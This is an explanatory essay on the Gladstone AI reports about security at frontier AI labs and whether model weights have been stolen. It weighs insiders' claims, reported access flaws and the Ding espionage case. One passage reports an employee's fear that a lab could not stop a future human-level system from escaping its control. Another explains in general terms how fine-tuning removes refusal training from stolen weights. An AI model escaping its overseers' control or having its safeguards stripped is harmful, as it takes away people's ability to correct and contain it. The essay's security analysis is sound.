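# What AI lab employees told Gladstone AI about security: the 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department

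## The report, its authors and its subject

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American consultancy, published a report on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The US State Department paid for it. Most of the report concerns policy, but during the work technical staff at leading AI companies privately told the authors that they doubted their employers could stop a skilled attacker from stealing their models. The authors named neither the staff nor their companies.

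*Defense in Depth* is an action plan for making advanced AI safer and more secure. Gladstone delivered the report to the State Department on 26 February 2024 and made it public on 11 March. The title is a security engineering term for overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not bring down the whole system.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) uses "frontier lab" to mean an organisation that builds cutting-edge general-purpose AI and whose research aims at, or could plausibly lead to, artificial general intelligence. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms people in all economically and strategically relevant fields. Its examples of frontier labs are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Harris, Harris and Beall also spoke to people at Meta, according to *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*,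 the TIME article that broke the news of the report.

### The firm

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, and his brother Edouard, its chief technology officer, previously ran an AI start-up that went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley incubator, while Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was in charge there. They told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that they changed their plans because of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. They saw it as proof that models would keep improving as developers made them larger. They discussed the idea with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other labs, left their company, and spent a year doing technical research and briefing defence officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. They therefore had friends inside the labs well before they received any government money, and those friendships later helped them gather testimony.

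Mark Beall, the third author, told VentureBeat (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*) that he had been head of AI policy at the US Defense Department. He was Gladstone's chief executive when the firm first pitched to the State Department. By the time the report came out, he had left to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning). It launched on the day the report came out, with the stated goal of getting AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024.

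Gladstone had four people in 2024 and mainly provided technical briefings and training on AI to government employees. Journalists give its founding year as either 2021 or 2022 because there are two companies, one started in each year. HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal award records, lists October 2021 as the start date for Gladstone AI USA, Inc. (*Gladstone Ai Usa*) and August 2022 for Gladstone.AI, Inc., whose main line of business is computer training (*Gladstone.Ai*). Both companies are headquartered in Alexandria, Virginia.

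The firm has since gained a larger customer, the Air Force. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, an entry in a directory of federal contractors, lists about $1.3 million in federal awards, mainly from the Air Force. A June 2025 contract to modernise flight testing with AI has a ceiling just under $5 million, according to HigherGov's *FA930125D0005*. Gladstone earns its income from officials who think AI deserves their attention, though this doesn't make the lab employees' statements false.

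### What the State Department paid for

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the State Department bureau that took up the subject, usually deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Harrises told TIME that before they found it in late 2021, officials elsewhere had agreed AI was risky but said another team was responsible. In October 2022 the bureau invited proposals for a study that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. TIME asked the department what it had decided and got no reply.

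HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022) reproduces the invitation. The bureau posted it on 26 October 2022, with proposals due by 28 November, and expected to make a single award of up to $250,000. The bureau wanted an assessment of the "proliferation and security risks associated with advanced AI", particularly during research and development. The assessment also had to cover accidents and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Theft of a model from a lab falls well within that brief because it is a form of proliferation. The notice predates the award, so it does not name Gladstone, but the bureau, month, sum and subject fit TIME's account of the contract.

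The notice also helps explain why sources disagree about when the report was commissioned. Gladstone's website, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, gives October 2022, "a month before ChatGPT was released". TIME, citing public records, and GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, give November. The department asked for proposals in October, and the window closed in November. The funding probably came later still. The most recent award that HigherGov shows for the older Gladstone company dates from 11 January 2023. HigherGov gives neither the agency nor the amount, so linking the award to this report is a guess. But the authors say the work took thirteen months, and thirteen months from that date runs to the middle of February 2024, about two weeks before delivery. If the guess is right,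 most of the conversations with lab staff took place in 2023 and describe the labs as they were that year.

The department offered a cooperative agreement, although TIME and most others call the deal a contract. A cooperative agreement is a form of federal assistance closer to a grant. The government supports work for a public purpose and takes some part in it, rather than buying a product for its own use as it would under a procurement contract. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) wrote in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, an earlier product of the same project, that a State Department grant had funded the survey.

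Each document begins with a disclaimer. In the 2024 report, the authors state that "the contents are the responsibility of the authors" and that their views "do not reflect the views of the United States Department of State" or of the government as a whole. The 2023 wording is a little softer, with the views "not necessarily" the department's.

The State Department commissioned the report, but the findings are Gladstone's. The department chose the question, funded the work and received the result for review. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone also ran workshops at which weapons experts from across the US government tried to find flaws in its analysis and recommendations. The department gave TIME no comment on the findings. The Washington Times (2024) attributed the security findings to "U.S. government-backed researchers", which was accurate about the funding but could easily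 suggest that the government endorsed them. The same State Department office later advertised $2 million for work under the title *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*, with applications due by 31 May 2024. Officials there evidently thought the subject deserved more funding, but this doesn't show that they believed what the lab staff had said.

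### The documents

Gladstone sent the department its survey of AI technologies, which the authors list as "Deliverable 2", on 3 November 2023. The action plan followed in February 2024, with a full text of 247 pages and an executive summary of 13. The firm put the summary on its website and gave the full text to people who asked for it, some of whom had it immediately. On the morning of publication, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, wrote in *AI Safety Action Plan* that they had read the summary and skimmed the rest.

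The authors say that conversations with more than 200 "stakeholders" informed the plan. The figure covers officials in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations, specialists in computing and security, and what the authors call "formal and informal contacts" inside the labs. Harris and colleagues do not say in the summary how many of these people worked at a lab.

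The summary doesn't contain the staff's statements about security either. Most of it sets out five lines of policy proposals, from export controls to a new regulator. The only unnamed lab employee in it is a safety researcher, paraphrased on a different point, that the risk will be most acute just as the technology seems about to deliver its greatest benefits. On theft, the authors write that inadequate security at the labs raises the risk that advanced systems "could be stolen from their U.S. developers" and turned against American interests, and they cite their own 2023 survey for this.

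A year later, Harris and Harris (2025) published a second study, *America's Superintelligence Project*, on how the United States could build and protect a national project to develop AI far beyond human ability. They spent twelve months interviewing over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data centre builders, and researchers and executives at the top labs. The public version, from April 2025, is 62 pages long. Some passages are blacked out, and the length of each gap is randomised so that readers cannot work out the missing words from its size. Beall was not an author, and the title page lists no government sponsor.

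### What an attacker could take

A model of the kind these labs build is a very large calculation. Text goes in as numbers, the computer multiplies and adds them through many layers, and a prediction of the next piece of text comes out. The weights are the multipliers. During training, the developer's computers run the calculation over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to improve the predictions. For a frontier model, this takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of running time. The result is a file of weights. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

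Whoever copies that file gets the result of the training without paying for it. The thief still needs software that matches the model's design and chips to run the model, though far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. Security specialists call this kind of unauthorised copying exfiltration. Unlike the theft of an object, it leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may notice nothing, which matters a good deal for the evidence.

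Developers guard against misuse of their models partly through protections on their own servers, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, logs of who asked what, and staff who can close an account. These protections no longer apply when a thief runs the model on other machines. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, so they remain in a stolen copy, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples. The thief collects requests that the model would refuse, pairs each with a full answer, and trains the model on these pairs until it tends to answer such requests. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

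The Harrises told TIME that how easy and cheap this was had swayed them towards one of their most contentious recommendations, that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. "You can't take it back," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat, referring to a model that someone retrains as a weapon after its release. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, likewise argues in *Beyond the binary* that nobody can contain a model after its release, and that others can retrain it to get past its safeguards. Both were discussing open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of stolen weights. If anything, theft is worse, because a developer who plans to publish a model can first test how much harm a retrained copy might do and hold the model back if the harm would be too great.

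Besides model weights, labs hold algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods by which they build and train their models. These include how they prepare the data, which designs they tried and dropped, and what settings keep a huge training run from failing. Such secrets can leave in a document, a chat message or the head of an employee who changes jobs, without a large file crossing the network. A thief who steals weights gets a finished model, but it will be out of date within a year or so. With stolen methods, the thief still needs chips and time to train a model, but can use the methods again for the next one. A lab could guard its weights very well and still lose most of its lead if its methods leaked.

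A rival can distill a model without breaking in. It sends the model a great many questions through the ordinary paid service, saves the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The rival never sees the weights, and the imitation is only as good as the answers it learned from. The developer has a record of every question, so it has at least a chance of spotting the pattern, whereas someone who copies the weights may leave no trace that anyone thinks to look for. Newspapers will describe distillation, theft of weights and theft of trade secrets all as stealing a model. However, proof that a rival distilled a model doesn't show that anyone took its weights, and a conviction for stealing trade secrets may have nothing to do with a finished model.

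A state-level attacker is an intelligence service or military unit with a large budget, skilled operators and time. It can buy or discover zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. It can recruit an employee, or put pressure on one through relatives at home. It can tamper with equipment before delivery, or stay hidden in a network for a year until the file it wants appears. It doesn't need the operation to make a profit, and its operators have little fear of arrest in their own country. A company that has kept ordinary criminals out for years may still be unable to stop such an attacker.

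## What the employees said about security

The best-known statement about lab security in the 2024 report appears in its full text but not in its public summary. Harris and colleagues wrote that, "by the private judgment of many of their own technical staff", the security measures at many frontier labs were "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker". Perrigo (2024) quoted the sentence in TIME the day the report was released, in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*.

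### The judgment of the technical staff

Gladstone AI summarized the employees' opinions in a sentence of its own. Perrigo quoted it exactly, but condensing many conversations into one sentence loses a lot. Gladstone AI uses "many" twice without giving a number. Only a handful of companies were frontier labs in 2023, so the number of labs can hardly be more than four or five, but the number of staff could be ten or a hundred.

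Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team had spoken to members of the "executive, policy, safety, and capabilities teams" at top labs. (Capabilities teams work on making models more powerful.) He didn't mention security teams, so the technical staff were probably researchers and engineers who build and study the models. They know firsthand which files they can open and what they can take home without anyone stopping them, but they usually know much less about what the security team logs or how many intruders it has caught. Their judgment is better evidence of how freely insiders could reach valuable files than of whether the lab would notice a theft.

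The employees were judging security against a high standard. Intellectual property (IP) includes algorithmic secrets, code and data as well as weights, and a sophisticated attacker who persists for months is, in practice, state-level or close to it. A lab could fall short of that standard without being careless.

In the next sentence of the 2024 report, Gladstone AI gives its own view that attempts to steal models were "likely to succeed absent direct U.S. government support", and that some might already have succeeded. The staff had judged the defences inadequate against a certain kind of attacker. Gladstone turned that judgement into a forecast, narrowed it from intellectual property in general to models, and added a remedy that suits its own plan. The forecast is reasonable if a state really tries, but nothing that Perrigo quotes shows that the staff made it themselves.

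Perrigo also reports a different kind of worry from other employees. One described what the authors call a "lax approach to safety", which came from a wish not to slow down. Another thought their lab had too little in place to keep a future human-level system from escaping its control. These fears are about what a model might do, rather than whether someone could steal it. Some precautions help with both problems, such as cutting a computer off from the internet, but an employee's doubts about containing a dangerous model don't show whether a spy could copy it.

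### The running joke

In March 2024 Edouard Harris summarised the findings in a Twitter thread, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted part of it in his review, *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024). Harris wrote that there was "apparently a running joke" inside one lab that its security was so bad that it did "more to accelerate the AI capabilities of US adversaries" than the adversaries did themselves.

Harris and Harris told the story again in the 2025 report. A researcher had described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", since spies were probably watching "all of our [stuff]". The brothers list the joke among what they heard between 2022 and early 2024, so it is almost certainly the same one, in wording they had not published before.

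The 2024 version is Edouard Harris's paraphrase, and his "apparently" suggests that he couldn't vouch for it himself. The 2025 version is in quotation marks, so it is probably closer to what the researcher said, and it includes the researcher's own hedge, "probably". It is also more specific. It names China, where the 2024 version left the adversaries unnamed, and it gives spying as the reason China benefits. Both versions report a joke that colleagues shared and one of them repeated to the authors.

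Taken literally, the 2024 wording could be true of a lab that nobody had ever broken into, while the 2025 wording is true only if someone is spying on the lab. Zvi thought the joke was "probably true", but he counted spying as only one of the ways China gets its AI abilities from the United States. Chinese developers also distill American models, learn from American successes what is possible, and use models that American developers have published, none of which requires a break-in.

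The joke mentions no device, account or network, so it wouldn't help anyone planning to copy weights. It is fairly good evidence of opinion, because a joke keeps running only if colleagues get it, so the suspicion can't have been one researcher's private theory. But people also joke about things they only half believe, and "all of our stuff" is the sort of exaggeration that makes a joke work.

### Laptops

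In June 2024 Jeremie Harris gave The Washington Times (2024) an example of the habits that would worry a security professional: "folks taking their laptops out down the street to the nearest Starbucks" and working there. He did not say in the article whether he had seen this himself or heard about it from an employee. Gladstone AI refused to tie particular problems to particular labs, to protect its sources.

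In a café, a thief can steal a laptop and a stranger can read its screen. Disk encryption and encrypted connections protect against much of the rest, including most eavesdropping on the café's wifi. An attacker who wants a lab's secrets would do better to plant malicious software on the laptop than to steal it, because the attacker can then do whatever the owner can do, in the office as well as in the café. That gives the attacker nearly everything if researchers can open the weights from their own machines, but only email, chat, notes and some code if the lab keeps the weights on a separate system that laptops can't reach.

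For comparison, Harris and Harris list measures from SL5, the top of a five-step scale for protecting weights that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. A lab at SL5 stores its weights on a completely isolated network, disables most communication in the hardware, and inspects devices routinely and rigorously. Under those rules, a laptop taken to Starbucks would never have access to the weights. Harris's anecdote doesn't settle whether the laptops he had in mind could reach the weights, which is what matters most for weight theft. It is stronger evidence about algorithmic secrets, because researchers write code and notes on their laptops.

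The same Washington Times article includes a vaguer claim, that Gladstone "learned of individuals running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision". This is the reporter's paraphrase of what Gladstone said it had heard from someone, who may not have run or even seen the experiments. The reporter connected the claim to the fear that experimenters might lose control of an AI, not to theft.

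The account of the laptop experiments bears a little on theft. An 800-gigabyte model won't fit in an ordinary laptop's memory, so the experimenters either had small models on their machines or were using their laptops to control a large model running elsewhere. Small models on laptops would be easy to steal, but they would be of little use to a thief who wanted the lab's best model. Controlling a large model without supervision is more serious, because it suggests that perhaps nobody was checking what researchers ran on the lab's main computers. The article leaves both possibilities open.

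The Harrises also gave the newspaper their own views. The team called various assessments of security issues "totally untethered to reality" when it came to national security. Edouard Harris said security was "far lower" at smaller labs that are not hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Microsoft that run the largest cloud data centres). The newspaper took him to mean companies below the top rank, though OpenAI and Anthropic aren't hyperscalers either. These are the impressions of outsiders who had heard a lot from insiders, and neither brother attributed them to an employee.

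### Managers and their priorities

Harris and Harris write that during their first investigation executives at some top labs "were shutting down calls for heightened security" from their own researchers. They are paraphrasing an unknown number of complaints, and they don't name an executive or explain what any researcher had asked for. A disappointed researcher could use the same words for an executive who turned down a costly, badly argued proposal and for one who ordered a researcher to stop asking.

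During a lab tour in that period, a researcher discreetly took Jeremie Harris aside, told him "I would urge you to be more ambitious", and asked the authors to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. Harris's account of this is firsthand. The researcher's request was about who should run the research, but the authors connect it to security by adding that many insiders felt their labs were brushing off security concerns.

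Leopold Aschenbrenner is one of the few employees identified by name. As a researcher at OpenAI, he wrote an internal memo criticising what he considered its poor security. OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Harris and Harris mention the memo and the firing together and redact the passage that follows, so a reader may well conclude that OpenAI fired him over the memo, but the visible text doesn't claim this. Aschenbrenner also described lab security firsthand in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, a long essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He wrote that the labs' secrets got the protection one would give "random SaaS software", meaning ordinary business software that customers rent online.

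Former insiders told Harris and Harris that poor controls at many labs began with "a cultural bias towards speed over security". Harris and Harris themselves go further, describing a deep aversion to anything more than token measures and attributing some of it to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. They quote no employee on that part.

Gladstone AI also writes that most lab executives "aren't pricing in how effective nation-state espionage can be". In a footnote, a former OpenAI researcher objects that this is wrong, at least about OpenAI. "It's that they don't care," he said. He said the leaders know they will get away with bad security because nobody will fire them for it, but if they tightened security and fell behind in the race, they would lose their power and their "chance at glory". He thought they expected at most a mild penalty from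 the government. He added that they "aren't idiots" and knew that China had probably got in already.

He hedged this more carefully than the report hedges most of its own claims, calling it a guess and adding, "I don't have direct knowledge of what they are thinking". The report notes that not everyone shares his view. He is quoted directly, with few intermediaries, but the quotation is one person's interpretation of what other people think.

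The disagreement matters because the two views call for different remedies. Harris and Harris recommend that the government regularly brief the labs on threats and quickly declassify whatever would help them. That might work on people who underestimate spies, and there is some sign that such people exist. One lab security official reportedly inferred that China had stolen nothing because no lookalike Chinese models had appeared. Briefings would do little to sway executives who already understand the risk and prefer to take it. For them, somebody would have to change the incentives, through fines, contract terms or the liability law that Harris and colleagues proposed in 2024. The 2024 summary is rather close to the dissenting researcher's view, since it says that competition pushes labs to invest in capabilities "at the expense of safety and security".

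### Two flaws at OpenAI

The most detailed statement in the 2025 report comes from a former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same one who thought the leaders didn't care. Harris and Harris paraphrase him as saying he had known of several critical vulnerabilities. One was an access flaw that let users take some action, which Harris and Harris black out, "such as granting access to the weights" of the lab's most valuable model.

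Later he also learned of a flaw that he thought would have let any employee copy weights off the lab's servers without detection. Red teamers, who attack systems to find their faults, had discovered it. It was in the lab's internal documentation and on Slack, but nobody had fixed it.

He told the authors that security teams and management had heard about these problems and left them unaddressed for months. He didn't know whether OpenAI had ever fixed them. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives a slightly different account, in which only one of the two flaws was reported on Slack and left for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated.

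If the researcher was right, an attacker could have stolen the weights by first getting into one employee's laptop, perhaps with a targeted email. The access flaw would then have given that employee's account permission to read the weights. Sending the file out of the company would normally risk detection because of its size. At one gigabit per second, 800 gigabytes takes a little under two hours to send, and that much traffic to an unfamiliar address should set off an alarm. The thief could instead send about 27 gigabytes a day for a month and hope that nobody noticed, but the copying flaw would have made it unnecessary to spread out the transfer.

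The words "any employee" matter just as much. If a lab limits access to its weights to a small group, a spy has to recruit or hack someone in that group. While both flaws were unfixed, the spy could have targeted the least careful person in the company. Of everything the staff described, this would have been the most useful to someone trying to copy weights. The café laptops offer at best a way in, and what an attacker could reach from there depends on access controls and monitoring. Management priorities determine how long a known flaw stays open.

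The researcher seems to have known about the access flaw himself. He was passing on the red teamers' findings about the copying flaw, so that account is one step less direct. "Undetected" is the least certain part, because a researcher would seldom know every alarm the security team had set. The existence of the flaw is better supported, because he described a written record that people at OpenAI could look up.

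Harris and Harris reason in a footnote that adversaries such as China were likely aware of these flaws, since word of the flaws had reached the two of them. The inference isn't strong, because the researcher chose to confide in people he had some reason to trust. A spy could have read about the copying flaw on OpenAI's Slack, but only if the spy already had access to it.

### Secrets that leave in conversation

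Harris and Harris write that the current and former lab researchers they interviewed generally believed that some individual algorithmic insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. This is their paraphrase of a shared opinion, and six pages later they give the time as five minutes. In their hypothetical example, a model that costs $10 billion to train with public methods costs $1 billion with stolen ones. They point out that Aschenbrenner made the same claim under his own name.

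A senior researcher at a leading lab told Gladstone AI that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were born abroad, and that "a pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. These are rough estimates, and the researcher accuses nobody in the quoted words. The report's account of the threat comes from former intelligence and defence officials. They said that China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency, pressures people through relatives and property in China, and that its targets include some American citizens of Chinese origin. The officials may well be right about this method, but the researcher's remark is about who works at the labs and isn't evidence that any of them gave way to pressure.

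Gladstone also criticises labs for hiring through social networks with almost no thought for national security. It writes that its team, then independent researchers, was receiving updates on proprietary training runs as far back as 2020, and that "leaks remain extremely common". Because the team received these leaks itself, its account is better evidence of loose talk than any of the opinions it collected, though it doesn't show whether the same contacts could have copied a model.

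Several researchers told Harris and Harris that security at the labs had "improved somewhat in the past year". In the same sentence, Harris and Harris call it "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks", though it's not clear whether the researchers put it so strongly. They don't name a lab or a new security measure there. The standard is much the same as in 2024. A lab could fix both flaws the OpenAI researcher described, ban laptops from cafés, and still be unable to withstand an attack by a nation state.

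## Whether model weights had already been stolen

The former OpenAI researcher said a flaw at the company would have let any employee copy model weights undetected, but that doesn't show that anyone did. In March 2024, Gladstone AI suspected that a theft might have happened, and by April 2025 it was reporting that thefts happened regularly.

### Three versions of the claim

The 2024 report left open whether models had already been stolen. Perrigo quoted its forecast that, without government help, attempts to steal them were "likely to succeed", "if they have not already".

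Three months later Edouard Harris no longer hedged. He told The Washington Times that people were under an illusion if they thought American companies couldn't spend time on safety and security because China would catch up. He said that the United States had no lead to protect and that what it developed was "just being stolen on a routine basis". He called what was stolen "stuff", which could mean weights, code or methods, and he gave no example of a theft. The newspaper wrote that Gladstone had recently met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, so the firm may have heard something new that spring, but if it did, the article doesn't include it. The article's only anecdote related to theft is about a security official who thought that nothing had gone missing.

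In April 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that, according to lab insiders, leading model weights were "being regularly stolen by nation-state actors". This is a much bigger claim than either of the earlier ones. If it is true, foreign governments have held working copies of some of the best American models. The brothers also now attributed to insiders what Edouard Harris had earlier put forward as his own view.

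The sentence describes what the brothers learned between 2022 and early 2024, in the investigation behind the 2024 report. If insiders had already told them that states were regularly stealing weights, it is strange that they wrote only "if they have not already" in a report meant to move the government to act. They may have held the stronger claim back to protect a source, or an insider may have told them more after the report came out. The claim may also have grown in the retelling, so that people who thought theft was likely were later described as saying it was happening.

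The 2025 report gives some reason to suspect the last of these. It quotes two insiders on Chinese spying. The researcher with the running joke said that "probably" all of the lab's stuff was being spied on, and the former OpenAI researcher who thought his old bosses didn't care wrote that China had "probably penetrated them". Neither mentions weights. The brothers' paraphrase does, without the word "probably".

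An insider also probably wouldn't know whether weights had been stolen unless the lab's security team caught the theft and told staff, or the government warned the lab. Otherwise, the employee would be guessing from how easy a theft looked. The former OpenAI researcher described a flaw that would let a thief copy weights undetected, so employees couldn't know how often anyone had used it. Harris and Harris cite "dozens of sources" for their judgement that lab security isn't good enough, but they don't say how many people told them about actual thefts.

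On the page with the claim, the brothers link to a news story about a breach at OpenAI, an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast and a June 2024 Washington Times article. One of the three links is to their own earlier interview. They are more careful elsewhere in the 2025 report, where they discuss what happens "if" an adversary steals a new model's weights. They also write that the United States "should assume" China knows all of its labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. In a footnote, they say they have "no specific information" about which companies.

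Others who drew on the 2025 report made weaker claims. Perrigo wrote in TIME that, according to the report, labs aren't secure enough to stop states from stealing weights, which is close to what Gladstone had said in 2024. A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, praised the authors' "extraordinary inside access" and said that Chinese intelligence capabilities "probably already provide access" to important intellectual property.

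### The argument from silence

Zvi Mowshowitz believed most of what Gladstone said about the labs, but he noted in March 2024 that nobody had reported a successful theft of weights and no model seemed to have turned up where it shouldn't. He thought it very unlikely that every thief was disciplined enough to keep a stolen model secret, so he presumed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt, though he still found the absence of known thefts strange.

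Weights taken by ordinary people rather than spies tend to surface quickly, as two leaks show, though neither involved the best model of its time. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted a copy on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model made by the French developer. Users noticed its resemblance to Mistral's models, and the company's chief executive confirmed the leak within days.

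A security official at one of the labs reportedly went further than Mowshowitz. According to Edouard Harris, an insider described a conversation in which the official told an AI worker that the lab wasn't concerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling its work had appeared in China. As Jeremie Harris summarized the reasoning, no results of "[our] level quality" had shown up on China's public leaderboards, so "they must not have stolen". The Harrises were perplexed that anyone expected state-sponsored thieves to show off what they had taken. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, and the official may have had other reasons for confidence that nobody repeated.

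The Harrises have the stronger argument here. An intelligence service that published a stolen model would alert the lab to the breach and might expose the person responsible. It can get most of the benefit in secret by running the model for its own hacking and analysis, studying it for weaknesses, or letting a domestic company train a new model on its outputs. Only the last of these would leave anything for outsiders to see, and they would see a good Chinese model with no obvious link to the stolen one.

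Seeing no stolen model is only weak evidence against theft by a careful thief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and a 90 per cent chance that a state would keep such a theft hidden. Seeing no stolen model should lower the 20 per cent to about 18. If the suspected thief is instead a criminal or a prankster, with only a 30 per cent chance of keeping the theft hidden, it should fall to about 7 per cent. Mowshowitz's argument is therefore fairly good against the second kind of theft but weak against the kind that worried Gladstone.

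It counts more strongly against the word "regularly". If each theft has a nine in ten chance of staying hidden, ten independent thefts have about a one in three chance of all staying hidden, and the 20 per cent falls to 8. Ten thefts by one careful agency aren't independent, so the true effect is smaller. But every extra theft adds people who know about it and copies that could leak.

Jeremie Harris explained why a theft could happen without anyone seeing the result, which answers the security official. But the lack of a visible result doesn't support Gladstone's claim either, because it would also be expected if no theft had happened. The claim needs positive evidence, such as a lab's own logs, a government warning or a copy found on a seized server.

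The official's test also fails in the other direction, because good Chinese models are not necessarily a sign of theft. TechRadar describes DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which appeared some months after the exchange, as rivalling the models behind ChatGPT while using much less money and computing power. By the official's reasoning, that should suggest theft. Yet even Harris and Harris credit V3's efficiency largely to three fairly simple techniques, which DeepSeek published, and they call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage". DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so a lab that suspected copying could compare them with its own. A lightly retrained copy would stay numerically close to the original, but the comparison would not catch a model trained on the outputs of a stolen one.

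According to the 2025 report, a former senior intelligence official told the brothers about non-public cases in which unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. If that is right, someone was willing to share stolen work, which casts doubt on the idea that state thieves keep quiet. However, sharing research notes is less risky than sharing a finished model because notes are harder to trace.

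Mowshowitz's guess that nobody had tried very hard deserves more weight than it got. He suggested that a state might prefer to wait until the stakes were higher before risking its agent inside a lab. Aschenbrenner made a related point in Situational Awareness, asking "who cares if GPT-4 weights are stolen" and arguing that the weights worth guarding were those of later, far more powerful systems. National security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed described a similar plan, in which China would watch a lab until it came close to superintelligence, take what it needed, sabotage the lab and let Chinese companies finish the work. A state with that plan would have had little reason to steal from the labs regularly in 2023, because each theft risked exposing access it wanted to use later. An agency might still have stolen early models for practice, or because access was so easy that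 it saw no risk.

Gladstone's claim also extends beyond China, since it refers to nation-state actors in the plural. The brothers think other powers have probably penetrated the labs too. They write that Russia lacks the chips and talent to train a frontier model but may have enough computing power to run a stolen one. Rankings of Chinese models would not reveal a theft by Russia.

### The incidents offered as confirmation

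Harris and Harris support the insiders' fears with a footnote that begins "These concerns were justified" and lists public reports of Chinese spying on American AI labs and cloud companies. The main text links to the story about OpenAI.

The OpenAI breach happened in early 2023 but became public only in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the stolen material included algorithmic secrets at most. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been wrong, since a company is not well placed to identify spies. Still,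 the incident is weak evidence that states have stolen weights, and better evidence for the view, which RAND shares, that methods are harder to protect than weights.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best documented because it went to trial. Before the trial, Harris and Harris wrote that he had stolen trade secrets and "siphoned them to Chinese firms". In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*, he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The Mountain View Voice reports that he downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December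 2023.

The jury found that the secrets concerned the hardware and software platforms that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. They would help someone build a similar data centre, but they were not model weights. Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Justice Department tied the theft to the Chinese state, citing Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China match the international level in computing infrastructure. It also said that he meant to benefit two entities that the government controls. The judge, Vince Chhabria, later set aside the espionage convictions. He found that the evidence didn't establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during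 the relevant period (Business Today, 2026). The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today gives the fine as $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500.

Ding's case is therefore weaker evidence about states than the footnote suggests. It does strengthen Gladstone's argument, because Ding kept copying for about eleven months at Google, one of the large cloud companies whose security Edouard Harris rated well above that of smaller labs. But two thousand pages are a much smaller transfer than a frontier model, and much easier to miss.

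The phishing case in the footnote was an attempted break-in. Harris and Harris write that a Chinese group called "Diplomatic Specter" had been sending OpenAI employees targeted emails, and they link to OpenAI's October 2024 threat report. OpenAI calls the group SweetSpecter and suspected it of working from China. "Diplomatic Specter" is a security company's name for a separate espionage campaign against governments, so the brothers seem to have mixed the two up. The attackers posed as ChatGPT users with a technical problem and attached a file that would have installed remote-control software. OpenAI reported that its existing controls had stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes, and it reported no loss of data or weights.

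The stolen Microsoft key was a far more serious failure, though it had little to do with AI. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a small file that proves who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can sign false tokens and enter accounts without a password. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at more than twenty organisations, including the State Department, which was paying for Gladstone's first study at about that time. Microsoft's cloud also hosted OpenAI's models, so it was reasonable for the brothers to worry about what else such a key could give access to, but nobody has shown that the group tried to steal a model.

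The footnote also mentions Chinese infiltration of American broadband providers and the theft of private data used to train AI models. Training data is valuable to a rival, but a rival who stole it would still have to train a model.

### Distillation

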